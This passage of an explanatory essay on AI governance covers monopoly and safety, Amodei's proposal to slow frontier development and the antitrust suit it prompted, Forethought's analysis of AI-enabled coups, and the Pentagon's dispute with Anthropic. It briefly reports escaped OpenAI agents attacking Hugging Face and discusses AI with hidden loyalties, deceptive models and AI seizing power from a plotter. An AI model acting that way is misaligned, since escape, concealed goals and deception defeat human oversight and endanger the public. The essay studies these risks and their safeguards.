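Some of the industry's suppliers are much closer to monopolies than the developers are. The Taiwanese company TSMC has what Felstead calls a "near monopoly" over advanced chips, and it depends on ASML's machines. Either company could hold back every developer at once. Developers that own data centres may also have power over those that rent from them, such as Anthropic, which rents from Google and SpaceXAI.

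A company can also shut out its rivals through exclusive contracts, even in a market that is not a natural monopoly. The social network X and SpaceXAI, both controlled by Elon Musk, are suing over a deal that built ChatGPT into Apple's devices. In October they urged a Texas judge to let a jury decide whether the deal had closed the market to competitors, according to Koenig's (2026) *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*. ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft, claiming it harmed them by forcing OpenAI to use only its cloud computing, but a California judge dismissed the antitrust part of their case, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

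### How a monopoly would affect safety

A sole developer could be more careful than one with competitors. Suppose three more months of safety testing would cost a developer $1 billion in delayed sales but save it $2 billion in expected lawsuits and lost business. A sole developer would run the tests, because its customers would have to wait. A developer with a close rival might lose another $3 billion from customers who switched permanently, so it would skip the tests. But if most of the harm fell on outsiders, even a sole developer would have little reason to run them.

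Users and critics would also lose much of their influence. A hospital that found the only model unreliable could not switch to another, and an engineer who resigned over safety could not join a more careful competitor. If the developer claimed that a safeguard was technically impossible, nobody could point to a rival that had already built it.

People's choices between AI developers seem to affect how the developers behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in praising Anthropic's influence, but employers competing for scarce engineers plausibly copy what attracts them, and a sole employer would not face this pressure.

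Governments often deal with natural monopolies by letting one company serve everyone and regulating its prices and quality. With AI, the regulator would have no other developer to compare the monopolist with, and it would hesitate to suspend a model that every hospital and bank relied on. A monopoly is therefore most likely to help safety if the regulator can run its own tests and the public can manage for a while without the newest model.

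### Amodei's proposal to slow development

Several developers can also try to gain a monopolist's freedom to be careful by slowing down together. Amodei proposed this on 12 September 2026 because he feared that AI that builds its own successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

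Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He does not want to halt training, and proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models during training.
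2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which a company can take without any agreement with a competitor. The second step caused most of the dispute. Developers might agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they run or the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei acknowledged that such agreements could conflict with American antitrust law. He suggested that the government mediate or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports.

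Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of Amodei's proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker measure than Amodei's, since a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

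President Trump rejected the idea within three days. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Chinese state media objected that Amodei also wanted to widen America's lead over China.

Amodei has since emphasised legislation more. In November he outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and would control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators.

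### The charge of a cartel

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that the plan would create a cartel and greatly benefit Anthropic. Some smaller developers have made the same charge, as has David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, the antitrust advocates Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

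An agreement to slow progress would be a cartel in the plain sense that competitors had agreed to limit innovation, whatever their intentions. It could also be very profitable. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on a new model, mainly to stop customers leaving for the other. If they agree to skip a year, each saves $10 billion, and their subscribers pay the same price for last year's models. The year might also give researchers time to prevent a disaster. Outsiders could partly judge the companies' motives by whether they spent the savings on safety research, and whether they slowed all progress or only the dangerous kinds.

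The critics also say that the plan would protect large developers from small ones. This objection is stronger against the plan's tests and audits than against its limit on capabilities. Expensive tests and audits for every developer would burden small ones most, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. A limit on capabilities would first restrict the developers at the frontier, which would give the others time to catch up. Anthropic itself has warned that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up.

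The American Conservative also objects to the evaluators, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. Evaluators are supposed to stop developers from secretly breaking their promises, so outsiders have reason to worry if one depends on a developer for that much money. But an agreement would be hard to enforce without evaluators because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

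Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis, agreeing that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to entrusting so much power to the head of the company that is currently winning the race. This objection is stronger than the accusation of bad faith because it would hold even if every chief executive were sincere. A few executives would still decide how much risk and delay the public should accept, and voters could not remove them.

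### Buist v. Anthropic

The dispute reached court within a week. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

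According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when the leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They say most of it happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow AI development for safety and do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to a private agreement between the companies, because the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if such agreements controlled its safety.

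To win, the plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin work. The remark could mean that OpenAI would limit its progress together with its rivals, or only that it would admit evaluators on its own. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. It helps the defence that the executives described the plan differently and that a company may pause for its own reasons after an accident.

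Musk's remark about withholding new capabilities from the public may help the plaintiffs more, since subscribers pay for those capabilities. The plaintiffs would still have to show what they lost, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

The court has not decided whether there was an agreement. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to separate it from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). In early October, the court had not yet certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not represent other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

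### When an agreement to limit output is lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, and usually decide by weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the "rule of reason". But they treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification.

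The choice between these two tests could determine whether a pacing agreement is lawful. Under the per se rule, the developers would lose even if they proved that they had prevented a catastrophe. Under the rule of reason, they could argue that the agreement was justified, though a court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

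Developers can reply that the engineers banned all competitive bidding, whether or not a project was dangerous, while a pause that begins when a model fails a specific test and ends when its developer fixes the problem restricts much less. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) suggests that a court might also treat such a pause more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a developer's lawyers would want to test this in court. A losing company pays three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

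The legal risk depends on how a pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one developer's failed test leads the others to stop work on similar models. He compares several versions of it with a pause required by law:

| Type of pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
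| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still restricts the others |
| Developers sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| A statute requires every developer to pause | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

To make a private pause work, developers would need written commitments, notices to one another, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could use each of these in court to prove that an agreement existed. Vague public promises are legally safer, but developers can easily break them.

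Many other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement between companies to slow down with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already released. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may explain that limit and may also discourage cooperation that a court would allow.

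Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law for cooperation before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests extending it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a public, temporary and reviewable process. A 2015 law lets competitors share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and Congress could do the same for information about dangerous AI behaviour.

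The two federal antitrust agencies could act sooner. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry on the subject. In its response, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that the main question is whether cooperation is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that standard, joint safety testing should be acceptable, while a joint slowdown would need a special justification.

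A statute seems the best way to impose a slowdown, if one is needed. It would bind developers that refused to join a private agreement, and elected legislators would decide how much delay was worthwhile. But passing a statute can take years, and Amodei fears serious danger within months. A narrow, temporary antitrust waiver under government supervision is a reasonable compromise if it specifies exactly what the companies may agree on.

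### The carmakers who agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

A European case shows why the wording of such a waiver matters. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The carmakers used a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies discussed the technology at regular meetings and agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

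The harm in this case was that nobody built cleaner cars. The case was separate from Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, and the Commission did not find that the three companies had agreed to cheat. The Commission reduced the fines because this was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development.

AI developers could keep a safety standard low in the same way. Suppose the law requires two weeks of testing before a release, and one developer is considering six weeks to attract cautious customers. If its rivals persuade it that two weeks are enough, they all save money and none loses customers to a more careful competitor. They can call this a common safety standard and truthfully say that they all obey the law.

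An agreement to test for at least six weeks would have the opposite effect, because any developer could still test for longer. But even a common minimum carries some risk if the developers also discuss their future plans, because a company that learns none of its rivals will exceed the minimum has less reason to exceed it.

The Commission distinguished harmful from useful cooperation, telling the carmakers that it had no objection to some of their joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and common quality standards for the fluid. A waiver for AI developers could similarly let them share accident reports and agree on minimum tests, while forbidding any promise not to do better than the minimum.

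## Seizure of power through a single AI project

Someone who seizes power with AI takes over the government, so elections and courts can no longer remove them. Regulatory capture and monopoly leave the government in place, so voters can still elect legislators who will rewrite a captured agency's rules, and a court can still break up a monopolist.

The head of the only company that builds frontier AI would be seizing power if the army's drones obeyed her instead of the elected government and she used them to stop the legislature from meeting. A president or a general could do the same with AI that others built.

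### Why refusal might stop protecting people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a detailed case for this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce.
2. These people can refuse, and their reluctance to obey illegal orders has been a crucial check on power.
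3. Sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do their work.
4. Developers or governments could make those systems obey one person or a small group.
5. A leader could then take and keep power even if almost everyone refused to help.

History only partly supports the second premise. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so refusal has often failed. It has worked best in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Some coups needed only a few battalions, because those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A plotter might therefore need AI to replace only part of an army.

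The fourth premise is more doubtful. Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders slavishly by default, and thinks there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. It fears that this pressure would give way in a war or an emergency, when officials want new systems quickly. Nobody can test this yet, because no army has replaced its soldiers with AI.

If the premises hold, a new ruler would also be unusually hard to remove. A general strike works because the country needs the strikers, so it would lose most of its force if AI ran the offices and power stations. The ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who helped with the coup. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies.

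### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. Here, an AI is "loyal" to someone if it reliably follows that person's orders or acts in their interests, whether or not it has feelings for them.

AI might openly obey whoever leads an institution, even if nobody plotted to make it do so. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival country. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. They may later carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

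A single project increases this risk in some circumstances and reduces it in others. If several developers compete and one refuses to build such robots, a president can ask another. A sole private developer might therefore be able to block the demand by refusing. But if the government owned the sole project, the president would be ordering his own staff to build them.

AI might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its institution while working for somebody else, most likely an executive of the project that built it. At present, an executive could hardly arrange this in a major model without colleagues noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink once AI does most AI research, because fewer people would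 be watching and one generation of models could pass its loyalty on to the next.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems would be much harder to find if there were only one project. Outsiders would know far less than the project about how to create or detect them. The project could audit itself, but the AI it used might have the same hidden loyalty. If there were several projects of similar ability, each could use its own AI to monitor the others' systems.

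The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. The number of projects with these capabilities can shrink as costs rise and weaker developers drop out. Access can also narrow within a project if its chief executive or a head of state demands an unrestricted model that nobody else may use. Today many researchers need the best models to do their jobs, but a project that had automated its research could restrict those models to a few senior people.

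A single project also makes it easier for a small group to keep the most capable AI to itself, because fewer independent developers have strong models of their own and no competitor pressures the project to sell its best ones. The project would have a good reason to restrict access, since criminals could misuse the same capabilities. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors and legislators, without publishing them.

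These factors can reinforce one another. For example, an executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could order them to build hidden loyalties into the models that the army would later buy.

### How capable the AI would have to be

Forethought accepts that its argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, including systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It responds to doubts about how soon this could happen by citing the many researchers and industry leaders who think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years. Once AI speeds up AI research, several dangerous capabilities might arrive at about the same time, leaving little time to agree on safeguards.

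This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that a coup is likely. A sceptic can accept that software will outperform human strategists and still doubt that robots will soon replace infantry. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. But it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

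A gradual seizure of power would require less than a coup, and no robot soldiers. Political scientists call the gradual removal of checks on a leader "backsliding". Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI, a president could have every opponent's tax returns checked for errors while leaving allies alone, and no civil servant would be in a position to object or tell a journalist. However, backsliding gives courts and voters more time to respond than a coup does.

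Many experts regard concentrated power as a serious risk in the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks over the next five years. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They placed "power centralization" among the five most severe risks and put the chance of a catastrophe from it above 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

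The panel also ranked competition between developers or states among the five most severe risks, but put its chance of causing a catastrophe at no more than 10% if precautions were taken. So it was worried about both extremes, and perhaps thought that ordinary precautions would be less effective against concentrated power. The difference between the two risks may be small, and Saeri and colleagues warn that slight changes to their scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Their definition of catastrophe is also broad, and includes $100 billion in financial losses as well as the global collapse of democracy. Power centralisation covers much more than coups, so the result is not an estimate of how likely a coup is.

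### Whether several projects would check one another

Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher with one project, but still serious with several. Some invented figures show how much protection several suppliers might give. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given supplier's military AI is secretly loyal to a plotter, and that each of three suppliers provides a third of an army's AI:

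| How the army buys its AI | Chance that a plotter controls enough of it |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% |
| Three independent suppliers, if a coup needs two of them | 0.7% |
| Three independent suppliers, if a coup needs only one | 14% |
| Three suppliers that all rely on the same AI project, if that project has a 5% chance of being disloyal | 5% |

Buying weapons from three suppliers makes an army much safer if the loyal two-thirds of its forces can stop a disloyal third. If they can't react in time, having three suppliers makes the army less safe, because plotters have three suppliers to target and need to subvert only one. Forethought also warns that separate suppliers give little protection if they all design their weapons with one project's AI.

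One project might also get so far ahead, especially once AI speeds up AI research, that the others could not match or even recognise its military and hacking capabilities. The lead changed hands often up to June 2026, which suggests that this had not yet happened. Rivals can restrain a project only if they know what it is doing, so Forethought wants developers to disclose the capabilities of their unreleased models.

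### Loss of control to the AI itself

A person who tries to seize power with AI might lose control of the AI. Forethought argues that a coup is possible whether or not developers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. If they do, someone could make AI serve a few people instead of the public. If they don't, a plotter might unwittingly use AI that only pretends to share his goals. His coup might succeed at first, but the AI could then take power from him.

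Preparing a coup would probably make losing control of AI more likely. The plotter would have to put AI in charge of weapons, remove the employees who might notice strange behaviour, and train models to hide their purposes from auditors. Each step would also help an AI with goals of its own. But the plotter would have strong reason to test whether the AI really obeys him, and Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable.

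Some precautions would help against both dangers. An audit that looks for hidden goals could find them whether an executive planted them or they arose by accident in training. Forethought also suggests an off-switch for autonomous weapons that works independently of the AI's judgement.

Preventing coups is in some tension with keeping AI under control. To stop a coup, military AI would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was legal. Such an AI might also refuse a legal order by mistake, and officers may reasonably hesitate to trust it to decide which orders to refuse.

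### The safeguards and their enforcers

Forethought recommends several kinds of safeguard, and each depends on somebody being able to stand up to a powerful leader:

| Safeguard | What it involves | Who has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on lawful use | Developers train models to follow the law and to refuse to help create hidden loyalties. Contracts limit what governments may do with AI. | Developers' managers, and courts when a government and a developer disagree |
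| Audits for hidden loyalties | Independent experts examine a model's internal workings, training data and code. | Auditors with enough skill, and with access that the developer cannot withdraw |
| Shared access | Auditors, many employees and legislators from all major parties can use the strongest models or monitor their use. | A board or legislature that can overrule a chief executive or president |
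| Several suppliers | Armed forces buy AI from independent projects, and no one person commands enough of it for a coup. | Defence officials, who usually answer to the head of state |

Rules on lawful use are hard to write as well as to enforce. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to be acting lawfully, and military AI would have to act on one view or the other. It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give the writers too much power. It could defer to a committee, but the committee could stage a coup itself. If it relied on its own reading of the text, someone might find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution, but recommends testing models on as many unusual cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

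Audits and shared access have to work even if a project's own leaders try to evade them, so Forethought wants several people to review all the code used in development and different teams to control different stages of development. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep copies in several safe places, so that others could check whether anyone had altered it. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with AI could evade these checks much more easily, so Forethought wants people to keep control of the separate stages even when AI could do the work.

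Safeguards could prevent some attempts to seize power, even if a determined leader would remove them. Forethought argues that many leaders who would seize power are opportunists, who might never try without an easy chance. This is persuasive, since a safeguard that takes months to dismantle gives others time to notice. Forethought also hopes that everyone will support safeguards now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. Such broad support will become less likely as it becomes clearer which companies and governments are ahead.

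Forethought's remaining reply is that a leader acting alone cannot remove some safeguards. It says governments cannot unilaterally change the terms on which developers supply them with AI. The US government's actions in 2026 tested this claim.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that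 existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

Both uses matter to the argument about coups, since autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders and mass surveillance could help a leader suppress opposition. The dispute does not show that anyone in the government was planning a coup, but it is still a good test of whether a developer can refuse a powerful customer.

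On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

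Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The deal doesn't by itself show that OpenAI accepted either of the disputed uses. But Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, so he clearly saw competition between developers as a reason not to give way.

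Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws against it. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that the much wider penalties were illegal. She noted that officials had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before declaring it a danger, and were still discussing work with its Mythos model.

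On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, leaving the department able to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work. The law in that case covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without any bad motive. The law in the California case applies only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

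This reading could undermine the first safeguard in the table. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse unlawful or dangerous orders, but a government could now cite that training as grounds for excluding the developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government models after deployment, but the majority still found that Anthropic's control over training and possible updates was enough to uphold the designation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

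The government has a serious case. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology is dangerous even if it means no harm. A company that could veto military decisions would have a great deal of unelected power. The majority mentioned the worry that a defence system might fail when soldiers needed it. Anthropic had openly stated its two restrictions, but the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation.

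However, the department could have dealt with this by hiring someone else. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties told the appeals court that no developer can keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to such a designation. They also accused the department of announcing its decision first and finding reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their brief illustrates that AI companies still depend on people who can object, a check that Forethought fears automation will remove.

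The legal outcome may change. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

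So far, a developer has been able to refuse the government, but it suffered serious consequences and could not stop the government from buying AI elsewhere. Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than they appeared, because they were purely contractual. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. A government willing to break the law could probably have ignored them in secret.

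A sole developer's refusal would matter far more, because the department would have no other supplier. But the government would also have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act or take over the project. With several developers, a refusal is easier to make but less likely to change what the government does. Congress could protect the public much better by writing the same limits for all developers into law. The department would then have nothing to gain from switching suppliers, and elected legislators would have set the limits instead of a company.

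## Fragmented rules and incompatible standards

Congress has not set common limits for all AI developers, so a company that sells its models widely has to follow each state's and country's requirements, even if they are hard to meet together.

Rules can differ without being fragmented. Suppose one state requires schools to tell parents when an AI marks their children's essays, and another does not. A school in either state can easily follow its state's law, and residents of the two states may want different things.

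Fragmentation is different from a race to the bottom. Suppose two countries each require six weeks of safety tests, and neither accepts the other's results. Both countries are strict, but a developer has to spend twelve weeks testing and may learn little from the last six. If both countries cut the requirement to one week and accept each other's results, they end the fragmentation but lower their standards.

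A useful test is whether people would gain if the rules were more compatible but just as strict. The developer that tests for 12 weeks would save six of them, but the schools and parents would gain nothing.

### Four kinds of harm

The mildest harm is duplicated work. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement in both New York and Illinois, listing their offices, main owners and contacts. They must renew it every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, and each state charges them a share of the cost of administering its law. Regulators duplicate work too. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate international bodies must each hire machine-learning experts, who are in high demand.

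Contradictory rules are worse, because they can leave a company unable to obey one without breaking another. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the CCIA complains of online safety requirements that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. But a company might satisfy both requirements by paying an outside service to confirm that a user is an adult and then delete the user's documents. Many apparent contradictions can also be resolved, though doing so is expensive. If a company truly cannot obey both rules, its only lawful choice is to leave one of the markets.

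Rules can also have conflicting aims, even if everyone can obey both. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). But HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, and from 1997 governments were trying to limit them under a climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol until 2016.

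Cihon and colleagues blame such conflicts partly on the lack of a central authority over environmental treaties. A single authority would probably have faced the conflict sooner, although it might still have chosen HFCs at first, when the ozone layer was the more urgent problem. A powerful central body can also cause problems. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures altogether for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules.

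Gaps appear when each rule-maker leaves a matter to someone else. California, New York and Illinois all exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Each exclusion makes sense, since a state cannot supervise the army, but Congress has not passed a frontier AI law to cover what the states leave out. A developer may therefore have no duty under any of these laws to assess whether lawful military use of its model could cause a disaster.

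The last harm is that systems cannot connect. On 7 February 1904 a fire broke out in central Baltimore, and crews came by train from Washington, Philadelphia, New York and elsewhere. Many could not attach their hoses to Baltimore's hydrants because the couplings did not match. The fire burned for about 30 hours and destroyed more than 1,500 buildings. Some crews improvised connections, and strong winds spread the flames, so nobody can say how many more buildings would have survived if the couplings had matched.

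Baltimore's hydrants worked with Baltimore's hoses. No city had lowered its standards, but each had little reason to think about its neighbours' equipment until it needed their help. AI regulators could make the same mistake with incident reports if each designs a form to suit its own staff and nobody can combine the results in an emergency.

### Four laws on frontier AI

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU's AI Act. The EU's reporting deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

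| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for large ones | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $500 million | Same | Same | No revenue threshold |
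| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Yearly independent audit of compliance | No | No | Yes, for large developers | No |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for audits and published safety frameworks | 2 August 2025 |

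Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a model that all three states share. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork". In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White find that New York has moved closer to California, but they call New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure.

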